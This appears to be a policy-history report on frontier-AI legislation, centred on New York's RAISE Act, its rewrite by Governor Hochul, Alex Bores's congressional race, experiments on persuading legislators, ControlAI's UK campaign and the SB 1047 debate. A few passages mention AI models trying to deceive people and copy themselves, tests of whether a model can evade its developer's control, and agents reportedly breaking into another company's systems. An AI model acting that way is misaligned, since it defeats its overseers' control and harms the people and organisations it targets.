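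Newsom later signed SB 813, which returns to the subject of those audits. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the bill creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. McNerney, a Democrat, said that people had learned "just this week" that powerful AI systems working with agents posed real threats to humanity. His statement gives some support to the idea that new evidence can win stronger rules in California, but it is only the senator's account, and the legislature had passed the bill before that week's news.

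## New York's RAISE Act: passed, rewritten and signed

New York's legislature passed a frontier-AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, after legislators had agreed to replace most of its text. Its sponsors were two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan, who has a master's degree in computer science.

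The RAISE Act resembled SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, so the warnings about catastrophe that led Wiener to write SB 1047 probably had some indirect influence on the New York bill too. Bores said he had narrowed and simplified his bill, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, but an industry coalition still opposed it.

### The text before the vote

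The bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, the same thresholds as SB 1047. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, so a start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have been exempt until its total passed that figure.

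These developers had to publish a safety plan before releasing a model and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. They could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime with "no meaningful human intervention". Developers also had to test whether a model could evade their control or help create another frontier model. Both tests would matter a great deal to someone who expected AGI soon, but the bill did not mention AGI, and most of it concerned near-term capabilities.

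Gounardes and Bores had already made substantial concessions by then. The version the New York State Senate printed on 3 June required an annual outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The next version, printed on 9 June, removed both provisions. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* counts this as the loss of two of the bill's four main requirements. The sponsors also dropped a requirement that newcomers write a safety plan before training their first large model.

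The 9 June version made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what a criminal did with its model. Suppose a terrorist group used a model to help design a virus. Under the 3 June text, the developer could be held responsible if it had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. The 9 June text required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the attack, and the group's conduct to be a reasonably foreseeable and preventable result of those activities.

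### A vote of 58 to 1

The Senate passed the bill 58–1. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only no vote and did not explain it on the floor. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 18 Republicans must have voted in favour. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, among the bill's 17 Senate sponsors. The Assembly passed the bill the same day. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the bill, described the support in both houses as overwhelming and bipartisan.

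The Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1, one of a long series of bills that went through without debate, according to the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). The bill immediately before it, which let the Nassau County assessor accept an application for a property-tax exemption, passed by the same margin. Senators argued at length in the same session about gas heating. Twenty-seven of the RAISE Act's supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it, but because other bills passed so easily that day, the margin is weak evidence of how strongly senators felt or which argument they had heard.

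Gounardes was the only senator who spoke on the bill, and he did so after the roll call had started. He said leading scientists and company heads were warning that the technology could cause "incredible harm and destruction". He cited Dario Amodei's New York Times op-ed from the week before, presenting it as a request for government to require safety plans. He did not mention the op-ed's prediction of fundamental change within two years.

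He also told senators that AI was "right now" fully capable of creating chemical and biological weapons. His office published weaker evidence that day. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

### How the governor kept control

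Hochul controlled both the timing and the text of the RAISE Act, even though the bill passed the Senate with more votes than that chamber needs to override a veto. An override in New York requires two-thirds of each chamber, which is 42 votes in the Senate, and the bill received 58 there.

The state constitution gives a governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session, but it sets no deadline for legislators to send the bill. MultiState (2025) explains that when the Senate passes a bill first, as it did here, the sponsor can have it held until the governor asks for it. Legislators traditionally wait for that request. Hochul had used this custom in 2023, when she let a ban on non-compete agreements wait from June until 22 December and then vetoed it.

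The RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul on 9 December, 180 days after it passed, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the bill would have died by pocket veto if she had not acted by the end of the year. The legislature could not have overridden a pocket veto, because an override requires the governor to return the bill.

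Hochul gained control of the text through chapter amendments, in which the governor and legislators agree on changes to a bill and legislators make them by passing a second bill. No law obliges legislators to pass the second bill, but MultiState found no case of a legislature breaking such a deal. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

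As a result, the text she signed on 19 December still contained the ban on releasing dangerous models and the original fines. Schwartz (2026) noted in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* that the enacted text still lacked the agreed revisions on 5 January. This probably explains why published accounts disagree on the act's effective date. The signed text was to take effect after 90 days, on 19 March 2026, while Andrews gives 1 January 2027. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025) lists a pair of bills, S8828 and A9449, whose description matches the agreed rewrite.

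The six-month wait also let Hochul propose a text that another large state had already adopted. In June, Gounardes told the Senate that New York's law on safety plans would be the first in the country, but by December Newsom had signed California's SB 53.

### The rewrite

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul's opening proposal replaced the entire RAISE Act with language nearly identical to SB 53. She treated it as her best offer, the sponsors could not accept it, and the two sides seemed stuck for a while. The final deal kept SB 53's language as its base and added several stronger provisions.

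| Subject | Passed in June | Agreed in December | Where the final term came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | SB 53 |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers give a warning in the safety plan | Hochul's proposal |
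| Safety plan | Published before release | Published, with measures described in detail; not required before release | SB 53, with stronger wording |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | June bill |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | SB 53 for the first; a new figure for repeats |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's emergency-services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Won by the sponsors |

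The change from spending to revenue matters most for companies that have investors but few customers. The June bill would have covered a start-up that raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on training a model and sold nothing, but the revenue test does not, however dangerous the model. City & State adds that the June test would have reached developers that had spent more than $100 million on training in countries such as China, where developers tend to have lower revenues.

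The original fines matched those SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered. Hochul pressed for the fines to be cut, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The new maximum for a repeat violation is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed the revenue threshold.

Keeping the 72-hour reporting deadline was the sponsors' clearest success, because SB 53 normally allows 15 days. The sponsors and City & State say that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the clock. Hochul's approval message, as Berman and Oberfield quote it, mentions only a determination that one has occurred. Suppose a company sees signs that someone has copied its model and confirms the theft a week later. If a reasonable belief starts the clock, the report is due three days after the first signs. If only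 a confirmed incident does, the report is due ten days after them, or 22 days under a 15-day rule.

The new office may prove more important than the deadline. According to the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the office will be funded by fees on developers, can issue rules and must publish an annual report on AI safety. New York officials can therefore add detail without a new bill, whereas SB 53 leaves updates to California's legislature. How much detail New York officials can add will depend on the final wording and on what the courts allow.

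Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The signed law does go further than SB 53 on reporting and oversight, but it omits the June bill's strictest provision, a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### The sponsors' window and the governor's reasons

The sponsors had argued from the start that there was little time. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law*, the memo accompanying the bill cited tests in which models tried to deceive people and copy themselves, and a growing risk that AI would help people design biological weapons. It also cited warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that AI was rapidly approaching critical risk thresholds, and people in the industry who did not expect federal rules to arrive in time. This is an argument for acting urgently because of near-term capabilities, though the summary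 gives no date.

In December their announcement claimed a "growing consensus among experts" that the window for dealing with severe risks "may close soon". One of its two supporting quotations is a warning that the opportunity to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely", a point Newsom's expert group had made in its June report on frontier AI. This wording is much weaker than "may close soon". The other quotation, from the International AI Safety Report, lists what near-future systems might do, including biological attacks and loss of human control, but does not mention a window.

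It is also unclear what would close the window. AI might become too powerful to regulate, which is close to the imminent-AGI argument. But Congress might also preempt state laws, or companies might become too powerful for legislators to resist, and either could happen even if AI stopped improving. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days earlier, so the political reading was at least as natural as the technical one. The announcement came out after the deal was done, so it is better evidence of how the sponsors wanted people to see the law than of what had persuaded Hochul.

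Hochul gave different reasons in her approval message. She objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She presented the rewrite as a set of clarifications, including standard criteria for the safety frameworks that developers must publish. In the quoted passages, she does not dispute that the risks are real, and she does not mention AGI or how soon dangerous models might arrive.

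The complaint about specificity fits some of her changes but not others. The June bill banned releases that created an "unreasonable risk" without defining what was unreasonable, so a company could fairly object that it didn't know what was banned. (The sponsors had themselves made the bill less specific on 9 June, when they dropped a clause requiring plans detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance.) But the spending threshold of $100 million was already as specific as the revenue threshold of $500 million, and cutting a fine by 90% doesn't make a law more specific. Those changes reduced the burden on developers, so burden was probably a large part of her objection.

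Hochul had two other reasons, which she was more willing to give in public. She said the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". She also contrasted her position with Washington's. "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI," she wrote on X. "I do." Vetoing the bill the week after Trump's order would have put Hochul, a Democrat running for re-election in 2026, on his side of the argument. This may be why she made concessions after calling her first text her best offer, though no published account of the talks confirms it.

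Warnings about dangerous capabilities therefore mattered most at the beginning, when they gave the sponsors a reason to write the bill and a list of harms to put in it. They seem to have had little effect on the Senate vote, which senators treated as routine. In the negotiations, the governor argued about compliance, and SB 53 shaped the result more than any forecast did.

Other supporters argued from present harms. The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether organised a letter from more than 150 New York parents on 12 December. In a November letter, a coalition compared AI with social media, which it said had run "unregulated over our young people for over a decade". Gounardes had asked in June whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt. These arguments had little to do with the bill's subject, which was mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, but a governor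 is more likely to worry about angry parents than about how a bill defines critical harm.

### Leading the Future

In their announcement, the sponsors said technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, but they did not break the figure down. The best-known opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them). Its funders include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

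The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The Tech Oversight Project says it launched in September 2024. That date must be wrong, because the project also says the group set out to align itself with David Sacks, the White House's "AI and crypto czar", and Trump did not name Sacks to that job until December 2024.

The super PAC did not exist until two months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, so it could not have influenced that vote or the sponsors' earlier decision to drop the audits and employee protections. In November, while the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision, CNBC reported that the group would target Bores in his campaign for Congress. The group called the June version an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership.

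In the last stage, Leading the Future did not frighten the sponsors into accepting Hochul's text. They held out and got a stronger law than she had offered. There is no direct evidence that the group influenced Hochul by showing her how much opponents were willing to spend. Technology companies were also lobbying her by ordinary means, and Berman and Oberfield say this lobbying led her to soften the bill.

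Industry also influenced the RAISE Act without the help of a super PAC. When Hochul copied SB 53, she brought to New York the concessions that AI developers had already won in California, such as the one on audits.

OpenAI publicly welcomed the final law, even though Brockman was helping to fund the campaign against Bores. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the New York Times that having similar laws in New York and California was "a big step in the right direction", although he still preferred a single federal standard. Anthropic also expressed support. This suggests that by December the large developers could accept the provisions that remained.

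### Bores's race for Congress

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, and made AI central to his campaign. He proposed mandatory independent testing of frontier models, emergency plans that might include a kill switch, and later a tax on AI to pay people who lost work. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, by about 39% to 35%. Our Town's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"* gives Bores 34%. Jack Schlossberg came third with about 11%.

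Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, the most it had spent on any race, and he was the only candidate it had opposed. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much to support him. In all, AI groups spent about $27 million on the primary.

The spending alone makes it doubtful that the result was a verdict on AI regulation, because the side with more AI money lost. Lasher had other advantages. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had been his mentor and endorsed him, as did Hochul, whose policy director he had been. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to back his campaign, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Transformer considers Bores to have been the underdog from the start and reports that some people think the attacks helped him by making him better known.

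Bores's defeat cannot have affected the RAISE Act, which Hochul had signed six months earlier, but it might affect later bills. Leading the Future appears to have been copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, partly as a warning to other politicians. This would work only if legislators believed that Bores lost because he had sponsored a frontier AI bill. Some may, but he came within about five points of a candidate backed by the governor, the congressman and a billionaire.

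In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" interested in the race that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

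## Experiments and polls on which arguments move legislators and voters

Experiments can show which arguments work without relying on the reasons politicians give in public. If researchers assign messages at random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the message. Researchers have run such experiments on US state legislators and members of the public. Only one of these experiments appears to have varied how soon participants were told powerful AI would arrive.

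### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, working with a think tank, emailed the offices of all US state legislators (about 7,300) about AI and invited them to a webinar that December. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compares three kinds of email. Some told a story, some gave expert information, and those to the control group only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

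Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give two examples of the stories used in the emails. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Neither was about AGI or catastrophe, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release.

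An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on a link to more material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The Schiffs concluded that stories worked as well as expert information. Offices were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many would have engaged anyway. If each kind of email went to 2,433 offices and 5% of the control group engaged, that would be about 122 control offices, compared with about 156 offices sent expert information and 163 sent a story.

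Opening a link also reveals little about how a legislator will vote. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and a legislator who opposes regulation might attend a webinar to find out what its supporters are planning. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment closer to real lawmaking, in which state legislators were randomly assigned research on pending proposals. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with a frontier-AI bill.

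The Schiffs' results are more useful for understanding the stage before a bill exists, when advocates are trying to get legislative offices to listen. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. California and New York both have full-time legislatures, so a scientist warning about AI probably had a better chance of being heard there than in a state whose legislature meets for a month a year.

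### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not differ between the groups.

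The existential headlines did raise concern, though not by much. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm went up by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is as if about a quarter of readers had each moved up one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31. That could well be chance once one allows for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. (They had registered 69 in advance. If all 69 were false, a test with a 5% error rate would still be expected to confirm three or four of them.)

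Participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also concluded that the public worries more when the subject is close to home, such as employment or mental health. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they had a practical interest in the answer.

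The headlines' effect on support for a law is less clear. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development in the first experiment and about AI governance and policies in the second, but the main text of their article gives no results for either. Greater concern does not necessarily produce greater support, since someone might worry about extinction but doubt that a legislature can prevent it.

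### The stated date of AGI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing the imminent-AGI argument. They gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive on dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining workers, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), from Menon's university, UC Merced.

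This is weak evidence against the idea that a short timeline is persuasive by itself. Retraining is a remedy for unemployment, and people might respond differently if asked whether to let a company release a dangerous model. A line in a survey is also easier to ignore than Yoshua Bengio testifying in person.

Another possible reason for the small effect is that many people already expected AGI soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of the US public, the median guess was that AGI was two years away, excluding respondents who thought it would never happen. The median for "human-level AI" was five years, even though most definitions of AGI describe roughly the same thing, so many respondents probably had no firm idea of what AGI meant. Voters who guess a date for something they have just heard of may not be ready to act on that guess.

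Legislators' own expectations about AGI are mostly unknown, and no published survey appears to have asked members of Congress, the European Parliament or the California and New York legislatures when they expected it. Researchers did survey local policymakers in the United States, who do not vote on frontier AI legislation, in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

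No published experiment seems to have varied the predicted date of AGI in a message to legislators, which is the test needed to answer this question. Researchers could give half of a legislature a briefing that predicts AGI in 2028 and the other half the same briefing with 2045, then compare how many in each half co-sponsor a frontier AI bill.

Such an experiment is difficult partly because legislatures are small. California has 120 legislators, so each group would have 60. If 18 of those given the late date co-sponsored the bill, about 29 of those given the early date would have to do so for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An argument that moved five members could decide a close vote, but the experiment might not detect it.

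### Polls by campaign groups

Campaign groups have found large majorities for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 US adults wanted strong regulation, and that most did not support building human-level AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it was hoping for this result.

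According to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. AIPI, also an advocacy group, tried different wordings to see whether the answers changed. It recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, whose members may not be typical voters.

Answers like these show which policies people will accept when the policies are described to them. They are poor evidence of which argument persuaded them, because a person may want AI regulated like medicines out of concern about deepfakes, jobs or extinction.

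### ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has spent two years trying to persuade legislators directly that the technology could cause human extinction. About three of its staff began contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing connections. According to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 politicians had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures.

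Both writers of the post disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The number of signatories is still fairly reliable, because politicians have publicly put their names to the campaign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among them. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Des Browne, a former defence secretary, as one of the campaign's leading figures.

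About 48.5% of the politicians who met with the campaign and did not already support it went on to sign. That is a high rate, but there was no control group, and politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more receptive than those who don't. Many signatories also seem to have needed little persuading. Even if all of the campaign's roughly 160 meetings had been with people who had not yet signed, this rate would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures.

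The statement is also easier to sign than its subject suggests. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The last asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing her own party. The middle commits signatories to a stronger claim, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but doesn't say when such systems would arrive.

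Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the parliamentary campaign, told Ahmed (2026), "We have no idea when these systems could come into play", though Ahmed wrote in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that AGI could be as little as three years away. Berger said success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

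The campaign reached the House of Lords in two debates, but no law on superintelligence had followed by the autumn of 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), which reproduces the official record, a peer urges the government to recognise the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence from being built in Britain and seek an international ban. Ministers had already said in a written answer from November 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but they added that existing rules apply to AI.

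In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment had 11 co-sponsors from three parties and would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

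Sobel then introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, in September. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage the country's security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower national security measures.

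Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a legislator outside the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament allots them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. According to Mondaq, the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was set for 13 November 2026, and the bill was unlikely to get much further.

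An earlier British climate campaign suggests that ControlAI lacked broad support among MPs, pressure from constituents and public familiarity with its issue. Friends of the Earth began asking for a binding climate law in 2005, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion in support. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and the public already knew about climate change. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI's signatories in May 2026 included about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

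The government might also have resisted a longer list of names. ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, while AI companies and their allies went to ministers. According to lgonza, official records show that ministers held 530 meetings about AI with the industry side and roughly one with ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Meetings do not prove influence, but it was ministers who could have given the bill parliamentary time.

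By 30 November 2026, Burnham was giving a warning close to the imminent-AGI argument himself. He told a committee of MPs that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He promised to seek an international agreement at a G20 summit a year later. ControlAI may have helped prepare him to give this warning, since it had briefed the prime minister's office, though under his predecessor. But he cited the government's own AI Security Institute, and he was speaking four months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Both are more likely reasons for a change in recent months than a statement that had been circulating since 2024.

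### Applying the results to the US and EU fights

The Schiff experiment and the British campaign show that legislators will pay attention to AI when someone approaches them with a story or with expertise, and that some will publicly support a statement about extinction after a single meeting. Scott Wiener's decision to write SB 1047 after hearing such warnings fits this pattern, which makes that account more believable. In Britain, Sobel similarly took up a campaign's concern and then its draft bill. Neither case required anyone to believe a particular date for AGI.

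Neither the experiments nor the campaign supports the conclusion that arguments that raise public concern also help pass a law. Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 despite a favourable poll, so an increase of a quarter of a point in public concern would have given him little reason to change his mind.

The experiments also don't measure how much people care about the subject. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about extinction because researchers showed it to them, whereas a voter in 2024 could ignore the subject, and most did. This may have changed since. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined worries about AI with worries about data centre construction and electricity bills, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about catastrophe.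 But the poll suggests that experiments from 2021 and 2024 may not predict later political fights well.

The Schiffs' email experiment also left out the influence of party leaders. Democrats and Republicans responded alike to the emails, but clicking on a link does not put a legislator at odds with a governor or a Speaker. California Democrats voting on SB 1047 in August 2024 knew that senior members of their party opposed it. An experiment that tested only the victims' stories behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act would also have missed the White House's support for it.

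Personal contact may matter more in lobbying than the argument a lobbyist makes. In one experiment, phone calls from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill. In another, lobbying changed legislators' positions when the lobbyist took a staff member to dinner. If these results are typical, Newsom's long acquaintance with Ron Conway mattered more than a well-designed message from people he had never met.

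These experiments are weakest as evidence about the EU. No participant in the Schiff or the Hoes and Gilardi experiments lived there, and the decisive resistance to the model rules came from three governments trying to protect their own companies. Testing whether warnings about AGI could have persuaded those governments would require knowing how Macron's advisers weighed such warnings against Mistral's prospects, which a public survey cannot measure.

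## What advocates and opponents concluded about strategy

Advocates and opponents of these bills have published explanations of why they won or lost. Most were also defending a record, raising money or preparing for the next fight. The votes and dates support some of their claims and contradict the rest.

### Influence, or a bill that was too big

Supporters of SB 1047 blamed their opponents' influence. Scott Alexander, giving the supporters' account on Astral Codex Ten, concluded that rich opponents had been "optimizing for political clout for decades", longer than his own side had existed. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In May 2026 she told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that industry lobbyists had spent five, ten or fifteen years building relationships, many of them in fights unrelated to AI. This explanation is comfortable for the losing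 side because it implies that nothing was wrong with the bill. The same donors were still close to Governor Newsom when he signed SB 53 a year later, so their influence might explain which duties he rejected but not a refusal to regulate at all.

Dean Ball, who welcomed the veto of SB 1047, thought the bill itself was the problem. The day after the veto, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the bill combined a liability regime, customer checks at data centres, an auditing industry, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and that people had seriously debated only the liability regime. He advised the bill's supporters to pursue audits, whistleblower protections and transparency separately, and expected serious effort on any one of them to produce something sensible.

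Ball also warned people worried about extinction against joining a "popular front" with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked whether they should. Ball admitted that this could work, but he thought it would turn a group he considered friendly to science and progress into another anti-technology cause.

Alexander was not persuaded. He argued that Wiener had already weakened the bill a great deal and that the companies had ignored the concessions, quoting a saying he attributed to socialists, "That already was the compromise". He doubted that a slightly weaker bill would win over any opponents. He proposed comparing the deal Ball offered with the one the left offered. Sympathetic articles in two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, had surprised him, though he disclosed that the *Jacobin* writer belonged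 to effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff.

SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and some of the earlier bill's opponents did not oppose it. Newsom signed it, OpenAI registered no position, Meta praised it afterwards, and Jacqui Irwin, who had voted against SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, voted for SB 53 in committee. The main trade groups still wanted more changes. Ball's advice fits this history fairly well, because Wiener began with whistleblower protections and the computing cluster and added transparency later. It fits less well on audits, which legislators cut from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois did pass audit requirements, according to Qureshi's 2026 summary of the Revanur interview.

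Alexander had predicted a policy victory "next year", and Newsom signed SB 53 on the first anniversary of the veto. Alexander slightly overstated the vetoed bill's support in the legislature, writing that it was even higher than the bill's support among Californians, which he put at about 65%. In the final votes, 78 of the 120 legislators supported the bill, which is exactly 65%.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, generalises Ball's point, concluding that the heaviest approaches failed while more moderate ones became law. That is true of California and New York. But moderate bills could still fail in Congress, where the bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis never reached the floor even though it placed no duties on developers.

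### What the vetoed bill achieved

Scott Wiener discussed both bills on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, in October 2025, a few weeks after SB 53 became law. He said that SB 1047 had been a liability law, that this "didn't fly", and that he had therefore written a transparency law instead. He denied drafting SB 1047 in secret, saying he had texted a link to his 2023 outline to investors and technology executives and "you could hear a pin drop". He said some people who saw a draft told him it looked reasonable and later opposed it. He also said almost nobody objected until about three months after he introduced the bill, when a few popular accounts on X attacked it.

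The roll calls are consistent with Wiener's account of the timing. Legislators cast one vote against SB 1047 between February and the end of June 2024, and 29 in July and August. Opponents had been silent in the spring because they were not paying attention. Wiener was less accurate about the polls. He said they showed support "pushing 80%", including one that supporters and opponents had designed together, but Alexander puts support in that poll at 62%.

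Revanur thinks the defeat of SB 1047 had later benefits. The SB 1047 campaign, she said, taught legislators about frontier AI, built a working relationship with Wiener's office and led Newsom to appoint the experts whose report shaped SB 53. She added that one could even argue SB 53 would not have passed as it did without SB 1047. Qureshi dropped that qualification when summarizing the interview and wrote that SB 1047 "had to fail".

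The order of events supports the cautious version. Newsom announced the experts' work on the day of the veto, and Wiener used their report. The stronger version is true only if Newsom would never have signed SB 1047, because signing it would have given supporters more than they got in 2025. Revanur also weakened her own claim to credit by acknowledging that new reasoning models had already made Sacramento anxious and that her side had to negotiate away the audits. Her organisation's motto for uncertain times, "if you do everything, you will win", is hard to test because any defeat can be described as helping to win a later fight.

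Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, told Politico that SB 1047 "would have spurred Congress to act" and "could have bought us some time". The Center for AI Policy's *Politico: Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley Quash AI Safety Effort* reproduces the passage. Buying time makes little sense unless something dangerous is coming soon. Later events mostly count against his claim about Congress. Newsom and Hochul signed frontier AI laws in late 2025, and Congress had not passed one by the end of November 2026. State laws did help prompt the FRONTIER Act, but the bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing the kind of duties he wanted.

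### Experts who had taken sides

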